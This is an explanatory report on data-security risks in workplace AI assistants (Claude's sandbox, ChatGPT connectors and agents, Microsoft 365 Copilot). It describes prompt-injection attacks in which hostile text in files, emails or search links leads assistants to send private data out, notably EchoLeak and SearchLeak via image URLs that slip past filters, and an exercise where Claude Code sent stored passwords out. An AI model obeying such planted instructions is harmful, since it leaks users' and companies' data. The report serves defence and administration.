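Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025), warned that internet access "may put your data at risk" and told users to monitor their chats closely. The company's help page, *Create and edit files with Claude*, explains that hostile instructions in a file or website could trick Claude into running untrusted code, or into reading a connected source and sending its contents out. The page lists safeguards including time limits, a separate sandbox for each user, and a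 classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) that stops the work if it detects prompt injection.

Willison objected that the advice to monitor Claude amounted to "unfairly outsourcing the problem to Anthropic's users", though he was not sure what else the company could do. He guessed that approving GitHub's address alone created many ways to leak data.

### An approved address as the way out

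A few weeks later, Rehberger found a route through Anthropic's own address. He reported it on 25 October 2025, four days after the feature became generally available on paid plans.

According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, the hostile text was in a document that the user asked Claude to analyse. It could expose data available to Claude, including past conversations through the memory feature. The data was uploaded to the attacker's account on Anthropic's service for developers, in files of up to 30 MB each. The proxy allowed the traffic because the service's address was on its list of permitted addresses.

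Anthropic closed the report because it considered this a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. After Rehberger published his findings, the company told him that its reporting programme did cover such leaks. According to Techzine's *Vulnerability in Claude enables data leak via prompt*, Anthropic also said that it knew of the risk and that users should interrupt Claude if they noticed suspicious activity. Marta would therefore have to spot one unwanted upload among the commands that produced her chart and stop it before it finished.

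Less than three months after Rehberger's report, the security firm PromptArmor used the same address to extract files from Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works in a folder on the user's computer. Willison (2026) described the attack in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

Anthropic published its own account of the Cowork problem in May 2026, in *How we contain Claude across products*, writing, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The company had thought of the approved list as a set of safe destinations. It now argued that approving an address grants every function available there, which in this case included uploading files to any Anthropic account. The widely used isolation software had worked, but the proxy Anthropic had built itself had failed.

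The fix was a new check on traffic to Anthropic's service that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, which blocks requests made with an attacker's credentials. The first reply to Rehberger therefore seems mistaken, because Anthropic could block this route without changing the model. This fix is for Cowork. For the chat product, Anthropic's help page still lists the address as approved and warns of leaks, although the address could safely stay on the list if a similar check were added.

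### How much of the internet the code needs

Organisations that use Claude can now choose how isolated the sandbox should be. The last column gives an invented job for each setting.

| Network setting | What the code can reach | A job it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing outside; only packages already installed | Charting an uploaded sales file |
| Package managers only | Approved sources of software, including GitHub | Installing a specialist forecasting package |
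| Package managers and chosen domains | The same sources, plus sites an owner adds | Fetching exchange rates from one approved provider |
| All domains | The whole internet, apart from Anthropic's legal blocklist | Collecting prices from any public website |

Anthropic advises cautious organisations to start with access off, which is the default for new Enterprise customers. The same help page gives two different defaults for the Team plan, "off" and "package managers only", so an owner needs to check the actual setting.

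Marta's original request needs no internet access, and much office analysis probably doesn't either. Chico State, a Californian university, similarly restricts canvas, ChatGPT's separate workspace for writing and code. Users can run code there, but the code cannot contact outside sites, according to the university's *Overview of ChatGPT Edu Workspace Settings*.

Turning off the sandbox's network access blocks only the sandbox's own outbound connections. Anthropic claims that doing this eliminates the risk "entirely", but then notes that MCP connections stay open whatever the setting. An administrator who turns off network access but leaves on a connector that can send messages has not isolated the chatbot.

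The case for a hard limit on network access is that better model behaviour cannot replace it. On a prompt-injection benchmark that Anthropic cites, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a harmful request into Claude Code. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude read stored passwords for a cloud service and sent them out. It had no obvious reason to refuse, because the instructions came from its user. Claude Code runs on the user's machine, where such passwords may be stored, while the chat sandbox starts without them. But a company file in the sandbox is just as exposed if the code can send it out.

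OpenAI has tried to add functions to its sandbox without opening the network. In January 2026 Willison found that ChatGPT could install packages through an internal OpenAI proxy, run code in ten more languages, and download files from the web. The code still could not make its own outside requests. The download tool accepted only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, which makes it hard for an attacker to use hostile text to make ChatGPT leak private data in a made-up address. Willison tried to do this and failed, though he wanted to see a professional security researcher try.

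These narrower permissions are more useful than a complete block and safer than an open connection. They can also disappear without much notice. By August 2026, ordinary ChatGPT chats seemed to have lost the ability to install packages. The model could also attempt things its sandbox didn't allow. In *ChatGPT 5.6 uses the offline Python/shell sandbox to do HTTP requests*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that it kept trying to fetch web pages from the offline sandbox when it should have used ChatGPT's search tool.

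ChatGPT Work can do much more than Code Interpreter. Willison (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, called it "extraordinarily confusing and very powerful". Its code can contact outside services, copy software projects from GitHub and install the software those projects need. Shlok found that files persist between sessions on its isolated cloud computer, which has up to 20 GB of memory. The web browser runs on a separate service, so the agent can use sites the user is signed in to without seeing the passwords.

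OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has confirmed that Chat and Work will merge by the end of 2026. Companies that relied on the offline sandbox will then need to check whether it is still the default and whether an administrator can keep it.

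## Microsoft 365 Copilot: an assistant over an organisation's mail and files

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches everything the user can already open in Microsoft 365, the suite that includes Outlook for email, Teams for chat and meetings, and SharePoint and OneDrive for storing files. Code Interpreter, by contrast, worked on files that the user chose to upload. Copilot saves the user from hunting for the right document, and it can also bring up files the user never knew existed.

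Microsoft announced Copilot in March 2023 and put it on general sale to large customers that November. Redmond's *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft had sold more than 30 million paid licences by mid-2026, enough for about 6.75% of Microsoft 365 users. The figure had been 15 million in February (*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, in the administrators' guide Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026). Licence sales don't measure how often staff use Copilot or how much time it saves them.

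### From a question to an answer

Suppose Marta's furniture company uses Copilot, and she asks in Outlook what delivery dates the firm agreed with a showroom in Leeds. Copilot first searches for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the service that gives software access to an organisation's Microsoft 365 data. It might find two emails, some meeting notes and a draft contract. Copilot adds extracts from these to the prompt, and the model's answer appears in Outlook. Microsoft calls this retrieval step "grounding", because it bases the answer on the organisation's documents.

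Graph covers documents, emails, calendars, chats, meetings and contacts. According to Microsoft's privacy documentation, Copilot can also take account of the user's activity, such as the meeting they are in or the chats they had last week. Two colleagues who ask the same question can therefore get different answers, even if they have access to the same shared folders.

Copilot uses delegated permission, and Microsoft states that running inside the service does not let Copilot see everything in the organisation. If a user can view a file, Copilot can read it for them, so it can summarise a contract that Marta can read but not edit.

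Copilot also follows the organisation's sign-in rules, such as requiring a second proof of identity or allowing access only from company laptops. Copilot keeps each exchange in the user's chat history, which the user can delete. According to Microsoft, the data stays inside the Microsoft 365 service boundary, and the company does not use prompts, answers or Graph data to train the underlying models.

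If a firm already keeps its mail and files with Microsoft, this design avoids the second copy that a synced connector would store with another company. But it inherits any mistakes in the firm's permissions.

### How an old salary file becomes easy to find

In 2019, say, someone in Marta's personnel department put a salary spreadsheet on a SharePoint site and shared it with the whole firm, because that was quicker than entering the names of the three managers who needed it. Nobody else knew about the site, and the managers soon forgot it. In 2026 a trainee asks Copilot what people in sales usually earn, probably expecting a general answer about the industry. Copilot finds the spreadsheet, checks that the trainee is allowed to open it, and answers with colleagues' salaries.

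Every permission check in this example worked. Until Copilot searched for the file, only its obscurity had kept the trainee from seeing it.

Microsoft acknowledged the problem in its 2024 advice on SharePoint, warning that Copilot draws on broadly shared files that users may not know about, so they might think Copilot had exposed those files. In its current deployment guide, Microsoft calls oversharing "one of the most common risks" that organisations face when they introduce Copilot.

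Microsoft attributes most oversharing inside a company to settings rather than bad intentions. A site may be open to the whole organisation, or its default sharing option may be "everyone". A folder's permissions may no longer match those of the site that contains it. Staff also share with a ready-made group called "everyone except external users", which includes every employee despite its cautious-sounding name.

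Redmond writes that when Copilot arrived, many organisations had let files pile up for years, their permissions were "an unmanaged jungle", and their security depended on files being hard to find. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2024) reported that some organisations had found Copilot returning sensitive information because nobody had properly limited who could see it. The firm did not say how many, so these reports show that the problem occurred in real companies but not how common it was.

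Anyone with an employee's account could have opened the salary file, so a firm benefits somewhat when Copilot reveals the bad permissions. But it is better for an administrator to find the file during an audit than for a trainee to find it by accident.

### Hiding sites while someone checks the permissions

The full remedy is to correct the permissions, which can take a long time in a company with thousands of sites. In spring 2024 Microsoft introduced a stopgap called Restricted SharePoint Search. An administrator lists up to 100 approved sites, and Copilot and organisation-wide search then leave out content from other sites, except for some files the user already works with. The setting is off by default. Microsoft presented it as a way to continue introducing Copilot while staff reviewed the permissions.

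Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* gives an example much like the salary file. Alex, a marketing specialist at a fictional electronics company, asks Copilot about budgets. Copilot answers from a budgeting site that Alex can see only because the site's owner never set proper permissions. The administrator turns on the restriction and leaves that site off the list of allowed sites. When Alex asks again, Copilot no longer uses the site.

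The restriction has wide exceptions, so Copilot can still use people's emails, chats and OneDrive files, the sites they visit often, and files they have opened or that someone has shared directly with them. If Alex had already opened the budget, Copilot could still have found it. The restriction also affects ordinary search, even for staff without Copilot. Microsoft warns that Copilot's answers may be less accurate and complete because it has less information to use.

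Microsoft is withdrawing Restricted SharePoint Search. It blocked new use from 31 July 2026 and plans to end the feature by 31 January 2027, according to Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026). Customers have to set up a replacement themselves because Microsoft will not transfer their settings.

The main replacement is Restricted Content Discovery, which an administrator turns on for individual sites. It keeps a site out of organisation-wide search and Copilot unless the user has recently interacted with that site, according to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*. Microsoft began tightening how the control hides content in late July 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) ranks it among the most important controls for a company introducing Copilot.

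The replacement is less disruptive but protects less by default, because Copilot can search a forgotten site until someone hides it, whereas the old list excluded the site unless someone approved it. An administrator at Marta's firm would think to hide the main personnel site, but could easily miss the one from 2019 with the salary file.

### Labels, and the emails that Copilot summarised anyway

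Sensitivity labels are markings, such as "Confidential", that protect individual files and emails. An organisation can attach rules to a label, including encryption. Copilot will not return the contents of an encrypted file unless the user has at least the right to view it. Microsoft says an answer can inherit the strictest label among its sources, so a summary of a confidential report may be labelled confidential too.

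A company can also stop Copilot from processing labelled material at all, even for people who are allowed to read it, by setting a data loss prevention (DLP) rule in Purview, Microsoft's set of tools for protecting data. A finance director might want this for takeover plans, so that they don't appear in a routine summary of the week's email.

Microsoft released the version for emails in 2025, and it covers only messages dated 1 January 2025 or later (Microsoft, 2025). If the personnel department emailed the salaries to a manager in 2021, the label on that message would not trigger this rule.

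In early 2026 the rule failed for some of the emails it did cover. Copilot Chat summarised messages labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, although their organisations had set Copilot to exclude such messages. Microsoft attributed this to a code error. Other folders did not seem to be affected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* pointed out that a sent reply often contains the messages it answers, so some incoming mail was probably exposed too.

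Customers first reported the fault on 21 January. Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February and was rolling out a fix by 10 February. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, the UK's National Health Service was among the organisations that flagged the problem internally, and Microsoft had not disclosed how many customers the fault affected. It is also unclear when the fault began, so a company could not tell from the published dates how long its rule had been failing.

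Microsoft replied that nobody had gained access to information they were not already allowed to see, according to CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails*. This means the fault did not show one employee another's private drafts. But the reply does not answer the complaint, because companies had set the rule to keep Copilot away from material that users themselves could open.

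Microsoft 365 for IT Pros found it hard to see how Microsoft's testing had missed the fault, since every confidential email sent ends up in Sent Items. After the fix, it tested the rule with a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the contents. The rule worked, but the reply still confirmed that a sensitive message existed.

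Labels also depend on someone applying them. Microsoft plans a control that would keep sensitive but unlabelled files and emails out of answers from Copilot Cowork, its agent for longer tasks. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated release. The control relies on software having already classified the item as sensitive, so it can fail if the software misjudges a file.

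The table shows how each measure would apply to the salary file from 2019.

| Measure | Effect on the salary file | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the permissions | The trainee can neither find nor open it | Nobody remembers the site |
| Label with encryption | Only people with viewing rights can read it | Nobody labels the file, or the label gives rights too widely |
| DLP rule for labelled files | Copilot leaves it out, but the trainee can still open it | Nobody labels the file, or the rule fails |
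| Restricted SharePoint Search | Copilot leaves it out unless the site is on the approved list | The trainee has already opened it |
| Restricted Content Discovery | Copilot leaves it out if an administrator hides the site | The administrator does not know about the site |

### EchoLeak: an email that could take data out

Oversharing exposes data to other employees, but EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that the security firm Aim Security found in Copilot, could have exposed it to an outsider without a company account.

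Copilot had a similar flaw before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack discovered in February 2024 in which a phishing email made Copilot collect sensitive information from the user's inbox and put it in a link. Unlike EchoLeak, this attack sent the data out only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

The attack began with an email to an employee. It had no malicious attachment and looked like normal business correspondence, but part of its text was a prompt injection aimed at Copilot. The email could stay in the inbox until the employee asked Copilot about a related topic, such as the progress of a project.

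At that point, Copilot's search brought the outsider's email into the prompt alongside private company material. Copilot followed the email's instructions, picked out sensitive details and wrote them into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's application displayed the answer, it automatically tried to load the image, and the request carried the details to the attacker's server. The employee might have noticed what looked like a broken image, but nothing in the answer pointed to the email.

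Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack, although the employee still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The attacker could not choose when that happened. But people use Copilot to ask about their work, so an attacker who sent enough emails could expect it to retrieve some of them.

Microsoft had three defences in the way:

- A classifier looked for prompt injection in the material that Copilot read.
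- An output filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers.
- A content security policy, a list of the sites from which a web page may load material, restricted where the browser could fetch images.

Aim Security's researchers got past all of them. Delegated permission did not help either, because Copilot was working for an employee who was entitled to see the data, and the permission system did not control where the answer's contents went next.

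### The response to EchoLeak

Aim Security built a working demonstration of the flaw and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had begun work on a fix by April and deployed it in full on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft and Aim Security made the flaw public on 11 June.

Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against customers. It ran the service and was well placed to look, but outsiders cannot check how thoroughly it searched or how far back its records went. For at least four months after the report, companies using Copilot had no public warning that might have led them to look for themselves.

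Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Both described a flaw that an attacker could use over the network without an account or any action by the victim. News coverage generally gave Microsoft's score, although the database is run by an organisation with no product to defend.

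EchoLeak was an unusually serious demonstration of prompt injection, because it worked on a product built for companies and required so little from the person attacked. Reddy and Gujral (2025) go too far in calling it the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to steal data from an AI product in real use, and in writing that such attacks had previously been largely theoretical. Two years earlier, Rehberger had demonstrated the theft of private email through ChatGPT plugins, which were also in real use, and neither case has a known victim.

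### Which remedies would have worked

Reddy and Gujral propose several layers of defence. Before the model writes an answer, Copilot could mark text from outside the company so that the model treats it as information rather than instructions, and filters could remove suspicious text and links. Copilot could also use internal sources by default and include outside emails only when the user asks for them. After the model writes an answer, software could check it before displaying it, strip out links to unapproved sites, restrict the addresses from which the browser can load images, or ask the user before contacting an outside site.

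They then assess which measures would stop each stage of the attack. They expect that marking outside text would help prevent the model from obeying the email but would not stop the automatic leak. In their view, either strict limits on loading images or asking the user would stop the leak, but looking for personal data in outgoing traffic would not.

Reddy and Gujral based their assessment on public accounts and state that they ran no experiments, although one sentence of the paper refers to "our tests". They argue in the text that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, but their chart lists this measure as failing to stop the automatic leak.

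The text seems right, at least for EchoLeak. If the email never enters the prompt, the model cannot follow the email's instructions, so no data leaks. The measure would not help when a user asks Copilot to summarise the hostile email, which may be the case the chart refers to.

Microsoft has since built a similar option, a DLP rule that administrators can enable to stop Copilot and Copilot Chat from using email from outside the organisation. The rule is off by default. A public preview began in June 2026, more than a year after the EchoLeak fix. Microsoft has repeatedly changed the date of the full release, which its *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) now gives as June 2027.

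Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested the preview with a message from Google about payments. The message stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could no longer find it. *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) explains that the rule also applied to old emails, so users could get a different answer to a question they had asked before.

Marta would lose a lot under this rule. Copilot would ignore everything from her accountant, Daniel, who works for another firm, as well as orders and complaints from customers. The rule treats senders as outsiders if their domain isn't one of the organisation's own. In a group of companies that run separate Microsoft 365 systems, messages from colleagues at a sister company therefore also count as external.

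Microsoft 365 for IT Pros suggests applying the rule only to people whom attackers are likely to target, such as executives. That is a sensible compromise, since executives can often open the most valuable files. But attackers could still email everyone else, and a sales manager or payroll clerk may have access to equally sensitive data.

### SearchLeak: one click on a Microsoft link

In June 2026 the data-security firm Varonis disclosed another Copilot flaw, SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824). Its name and outcome resemble EchoLeak's, but the hostile text arrived by a different route, and Microsoft had to fix the flaw separately.

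SearchLeak affected Copilot Enterprise Search, which finds emails, meetings and files. A link to the search page can include the search terms, so that colleagues can share a search. Copilot would follow those terms as instructions as well as look them up. An attacker could therefore put a prompt injection in a link and send it by email or chat.

Once the victim clicked, Copilot searched their mailbox and wrote part of what it found into the address of an image. As with EchoLeak, the browser requested the image automatically and the data reached the attacker's server. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so checking where it went would not have protected the victim. Microsoft again had a filter for Copilot's answers and a content security policy, but the attack got past both.

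The example attack in Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) steals the title of an email. Companies often put one-time security codes in email titles, and a code can help an attacker get into another account. Varonis also lists salary data, acquisition plans and meeting notes as at risk, based on what Copilot can reach for the user, but its published example does not show the theft of a whole file. Varonis sells data-security products, which gives it a reason to stress the worst case, though Microsoft confirmed the flaw and classed it as critical.

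The researchers had earlier found a flaw called Reprompt in the personal version of Copilot, which also followed instructions placed in a link. They were surprised that the same method still worked in the business version, where they expected stronger protection. Microsoft appears not to have applied what it learned from the personal version to the business one.

Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* said there were no reports of attackers using it. The option to exclude outside email was entering preview that month, but it probably would not have prevented an attack, because the instructions were in the link and Copilot did not need to read the email that delivered the link.

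| | Link flaw of 2024 | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the hostile text entered | A phishing email | An ordinary-looking email | A link to Microsoft's search page |
| What the user had to do | Click a link in Copilot's answer | Ask Copilot a related question | Click the attacker's link |
| What it could reach | The user's inbox | Emails and files open to the user | Mailbox, calendar and files open to the user |
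| How data left | The clicked link | Automatic request for an image | Automatic request for an image |
| When Microsoft fixed it | July 2024 | May 2025 | By mid-June 2026 |

The severity scores don't reliably show which of the two later flaws was worse. Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5 and the US database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, and the US database gave it 7.5. EchoLeak needed no click, but the attacker had to wait for the right question. SearchLeak ran as soon as the victim clicked, and the attacker could choose what to search for.

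Customers could not have repaired either flaw, since both were in software that Microsoft runs, but they can limit what a similar flaw would expose. ThaiCERT advised administrators to review who can open what in Microsoft 365, because an attacker who controls Copilot can take only what the victim can reach. If Marta's firm had corrected the permissions on its old salary file, the trainee would not have come across it, and an attacker who controlled the trainee's Copilot could not have taken it.

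## ChatGPT connectors, 2025 to 2026: from searching files to acting for teams

ChatGPT needed connectors to Google, Microsoft and other companies to reach users' mail and files, because OpenAI did not already store them as Microsoft did for Copilot. The connectors OpenAI released in June 2025 found documents for one person at a time. By October 2026 ChatGPT could also edit those documents, start a task when an email arrived, and work for a whole team through one account.

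OpenAI sells ChatGPT to organisations mainly through two plans, Enterprise and Business, which it called Team until August 2025. Enterprise administrators can give different roles different apps, while Business administrators turn each app on or off for everyone. OpenAI also set different defaults for the two plans, so a release that changed a lot at one company could have no effect at another.

### The release of June 2025

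Team administrators could connect Google Drive to ChatGPT before June. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT gets smarter* reported that an OpenAI product manager had promised more connectors. In May OpenAI linked GitHub, SharePoint and Dropbox to deep research, a mode in which ChatGPT works through many sources and writes a long report with citations.

A much larger release on 4 June 2025 let ChatGPT search Google Drive, SharePoint, Dropbox and Box live during an ordinary chat. Deep research could use those four as well as Outlook, Gmail, Google Calendar, Microsoft Teams, GitHub, HubSpot (which holds sales records) and Linear (which tracks software projects). Marta could find a contract on the drive by asking a quick question, but she had to request a full research report to find one date in her email.

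OpenAI also released a synced connector that indexed a company's Google Drive in advance. Administrators could use MCP to build custom connectors to their company's own systems, such as a stock database. The company needed an MCP server that ChatGPT could reach remotely, and at first only deep research could use custom connectors. Once an administrator published one, it appeared in every user's list.

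### Live search or an advance copy

The June release offered Google Drive in both designs, and they differ in ways that matter to an administrator.

| | Live connector | Synced connector |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Waits for the other service to search | Searches an index that already exists |
| Freshness | Finds the file as it is now | Can miss changes since the last update |
| Copies held | Extracts that enter the chat | An index of the content, plus extracts that enter the chat |
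| Permission changes | Apply at the next search | Apply after the next update |

OpenAI promoted the synced design for the quality of its answers as well as its speed. In August 2025, it released a synced GitHub connector and recommended it over the live version. An index built in advance can match passages by meaning, but a live search depends on what the other company's search engine can do. In OpenAI's Slack app of October 2025, for example, customers on Slack's more expensive plans with AI enabled could search by meaning, while everyone else could search only by keyword.

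Copying the permissions along with the files was the harder part of the synced design. In October 2025 OpenAI added a SharePoint connector that an administrator could set up once for the whole company. The administrator chose which sites or folders to index, and ChatGPT matched each employee to their SharePoint account by email address, so searches returned only files that the employee could already open.

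The following April, OpenAI had to change how this connector read SharePoint. It had relied on the account of the administrator who set it up, and that person might not be able to see every file. The connector now had its own access, which also let it check membership of an older kind of SharePoint group. This made permission checks more reliable for customers, but a Microsoft administrator first had to approve the new access.

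A live connector does not use the index, but it still leaves material in ChatGPT. Disconnecting an account stops future searches but does not automatically delete existing chats, saved files or memories, according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*. If Marta connects the wrong mailbox, she has to delete those items separately.

### From finding information to changing it

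In late August 2025 OpenAI brought Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts into ordinary chats. Once a user had connected them, ChatGPT consulted them whenever they seemed relevant. Business customers got this on 25 August and Enterprise customers on 28 August. Marta could ask when Daniel was coming to review the accounts, and ChatGPT would look in her calendar without her mentioning it. But she also no longer chose when an outsider's email might enter the prompt. The ShadowLeak attack, which researchers disclosed that year, used such an email to reach ChatGPT.

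On 17 October OpenAI began a beta in which custom connectors could write as well as read, so a company could build one that created tasks or updated customer records. From 6 November Enterprise administrators could turn each action on or off, which let them allow a connector to read orders but not change them. New actions stayed off until an administrator approved them, but an existing action kept its setting when a developer modified it. An administrator who had approved "update order" therefore needed to check what it did after each refresh. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2023, when it struggled to keep track of plugins that changed after review.

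On 23 October, OpenAI launched company knowledge, which searched all of a user's connected applications to produce one answer. The user selected it below the message box and could follow the searches in a sidebar. According to OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*, it could run several searches to resolve conflicting details, and it showed the sources and extracts it used in its answer.

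Suppose a Slack message gives 3 March as the launch date for a new table, and a later planning document gives 17 March. Company knowledge could find both and let Marta open them. But if the production manager has since emailed a colleague to say the date is now 24 March, and Marta can't read that mailbox, her answer would be well cited but out of date. OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* says users see only what they already have access to, so two people can get different answers that are equally well cited.

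On 13 March 2026, OpenAI added write actions to its Microsoft and Google apps, which let ChatGPT draft emails in Outlook, create Google documents and spreadsheets, and set up meetings. From 8 April, ChatGPT could also send plain-text email from shared Outlook mailboxes and cancel events on shared calendars if the user had the right Microsoft permissions. Companies often use shared mailboxes for orders and complaints, so a badly worded message from one could reach a customer in the company's name.

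### Agents, schedules and triggers

OpenAI announced workspace agents on 22 April 2026. They let an employee build an assistant that colleagues can use in ChatGPT or Slack. The builder writes instructions, chooses applications and files, and tests the agent before sharing it. The agent can also run on a schedule, so Marta's could collect the week's orders every Monday before anyone arrived. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* described the first version as a research preview, and general availability followed in May.

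For each application, the agent's builder decides whether users sign in with their own accounts or the agent uses a shared connection. OpenAI warns builders against using their own accounts for shared connections, because a trainee could then ask the agent about the builder's email. Enterprise administrators can control who may publish agents with shared connections.

Builders can also restrict what the agent asks an application to do, for example by allowing it to read only one document. These restrictions do not filter the results. In OpenAI's example, a rule stops an agent from searching email for the word "confidential", but another search can still return a message containing that word. Limiting the agent to a particular document is therefore much safer than banning a search term.

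ChatGPT Work, released on 9 July 2026, carries out longer tasks for individual users. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work to automate workplace tasks as AI race intensifies* traces it to deep research and Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent. A user could ask it to gather a quarter's figures from several applications and turn them into a presentation. The user can follow its progress, redirect it and approve important actions. It can run a task once, repeat it or watch for changes.

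From 25 August, Enterprise administrators could also let a new Gmail message, Slack message or GitHub change start a task. The permission is off by default, which seems right because, with a Gmail trigger, an outsider who knows Marta's address could start a run and supply some of the text that ChatGPT reads. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting advice, a scheduled task pauses when an action needs approval, which gives some protection.

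The Data plugin, added on 10 September, analyses connected business data and builds dashboards from it. A team can supply its own definitions of figures such as "sales", so the model has less need to infer what they mean than it did in Code Interpreter. An administrator may still have to connect each data source separately.

### What was on by default

For most of this period, OpenAI turned new features on by default for Business and left them off for Enterprise. In the table, "on" means an administrator did not have to enable the feature, though employees generally still had to connect their own accounts.

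| Release | Business | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors, 2025 | On | Off |
| Write actions in Microsoft and Google apps, 13 March 2026 | Off | Off |
| New Google Drive actions, 25 March 2026 | On | Off |
| Updated Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox apps, 27 March 2026 | On | Off |
| Workspace agents, 22 April 2026 | On | Off |

One exception, even in 2025, was the synced SharePoint connector released that September. A Business administrator had to enable SharePoint before anyone could use the connector.

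On 13 March OpenAI told Business customers that write actions in Google apps would stay off until an administrator enabled them. Twelve days later it combined Docs, Sheets and Slides in the Google Drive app and turned the new actions on for Business. The second notice did not separate reading from writing, but the first had described creating documents and spreadsheets. An administrator who read only the first notice could easily have believed that ChatGPT was unable to change the company's files when it could.

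According to the March entry, OpenAI automatically enabled Box and the other apps for Business but told administrators to review the individual actions. Some actions needed new permissions from the app's maker, so an app could be on without every write action working.

New features normally arrived switched off for Enterprise customers, but ChatGPT Work was off only for a two-week preview on web and mobile. It then came on unless an administrator had opted out.

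OpenAI has since relaxed the Enterprise defaults further. According to its current guide, new Enterprise workspaces start with a selected set of apps enabled, although apps added later are generally off. Existing workspaces kept their settings, so two Enterprise customers can have different apps enabled even if neither has ever changed a setting.

### What an app may do, and when ChatGPT asks

On 20 April 2026 OpenAI simplified the settings for what each app could do. An administrator could allow all actions, allow only reading, or choose actions individually. A separate setting covered actions that the app's maker might add later:

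- Enable every new action.
- Enable new actions only if they read information.
- Keep new actions off until an administrator reviews them.

The setting for actions that an app's maker adds later is easy to neglect. Suppose Marta's administrator reviews a file-storage app, finds nothing worrying and sets every new action to be enabled automatically. If the maker later adds the ability to delete folders, ChatGPT gains it without another review. The strictest option prevents this, but actions the administrator has already enabled stay on. Some apps lack these controls, and the administrator can only decide who may use those apps.

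On 8 June, OpenAI introduced approval levels, which determine when ChatGPT must ask the user before using an app that the administrator has allowed. OpenAI has since renamed the levels, and the new names mostly describe what ChatGPT may do without asking rather than when it would ask. The old and new levels in this table seem to match, but OpenAI has not published an exact conversion.

| Current name | June name | Reading | Low-risk change | Higher-risk change |
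|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Any changes | Goes ahead | Asks | Asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Important actions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | May ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | None announced in June | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

The default setting in June was "Important actions". ChatGPT asked for approval before taking an action that might have a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Sending a contract to a customer clearly qualifies. Changing one spreadsheet cell is easy to undo, but if that cell sets a product's price on the company's website, the company could lose money before anyone notices. Administrators concerned about such cases can require approval for every change in the spreadsheet app.

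Several checks have to pass before ChatGPT changes a file. If Marta asks it to add a row to a spreadsheet, Google must have granted the right permission, Marta must be able to edit the file, and her administrator must have enabled the app and the action. The approval level matters only if all these conditions are met.

These approval levels apply to conversations in ChatGPT, and workspace agents have their own settings. An agent asks before every write action by default, but its builder may be able to choose "Never ask" so that an agent scheduled to run before working hours doesn't have to wait for someone to approve its actions. A company that has set "Always ask" for its chats should still check what its agents can do unattended.

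### Team connections: the account sets the limits

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI began letting Enterprise administrators set up app connections for whole teams. Once an administrator makes a connection available, a team's owner can enable it, and teammates then don't need to connect their own accounts. OpenAI says the connected account determines what information a task can access and what actions it can take.

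Workspace agents could already use a shared account. The September release extended this to team tasks, which are recurring jobs that several people maintain. A task might post a project update to Slack every week, and authorised teammates can review the results and change the instructions. If the person who wrote the task goes on holiday or leaves the company, somebody else can take over, which is an advantage over a task tied to one employee's login.

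The drawback is the same as with the shared connections that agents use in Slack. Google Drive applies the team account's permissions, so a trainee can get any file that account can open, even if their own login could not open it.

OpenAI released @ChatGPT for Slack and Microsoft Teams on the same day. It also runs through its own account. According to OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams*, the assistant does not inherit the access of the person asking, and everyone in a shared conversation can see its replies.

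### Two teammates ask the same question

Suppose Marta and Priya, a trainee, work in sales. The company's price list, which both can open, gives trade customers a 20% discount. A file in the Negotiations folder records that a showroom in Leeds has negotiated 27%. Marta can open that file, but Priya can't. Both ask ChatGPT what discount the Leeds showroom gets.

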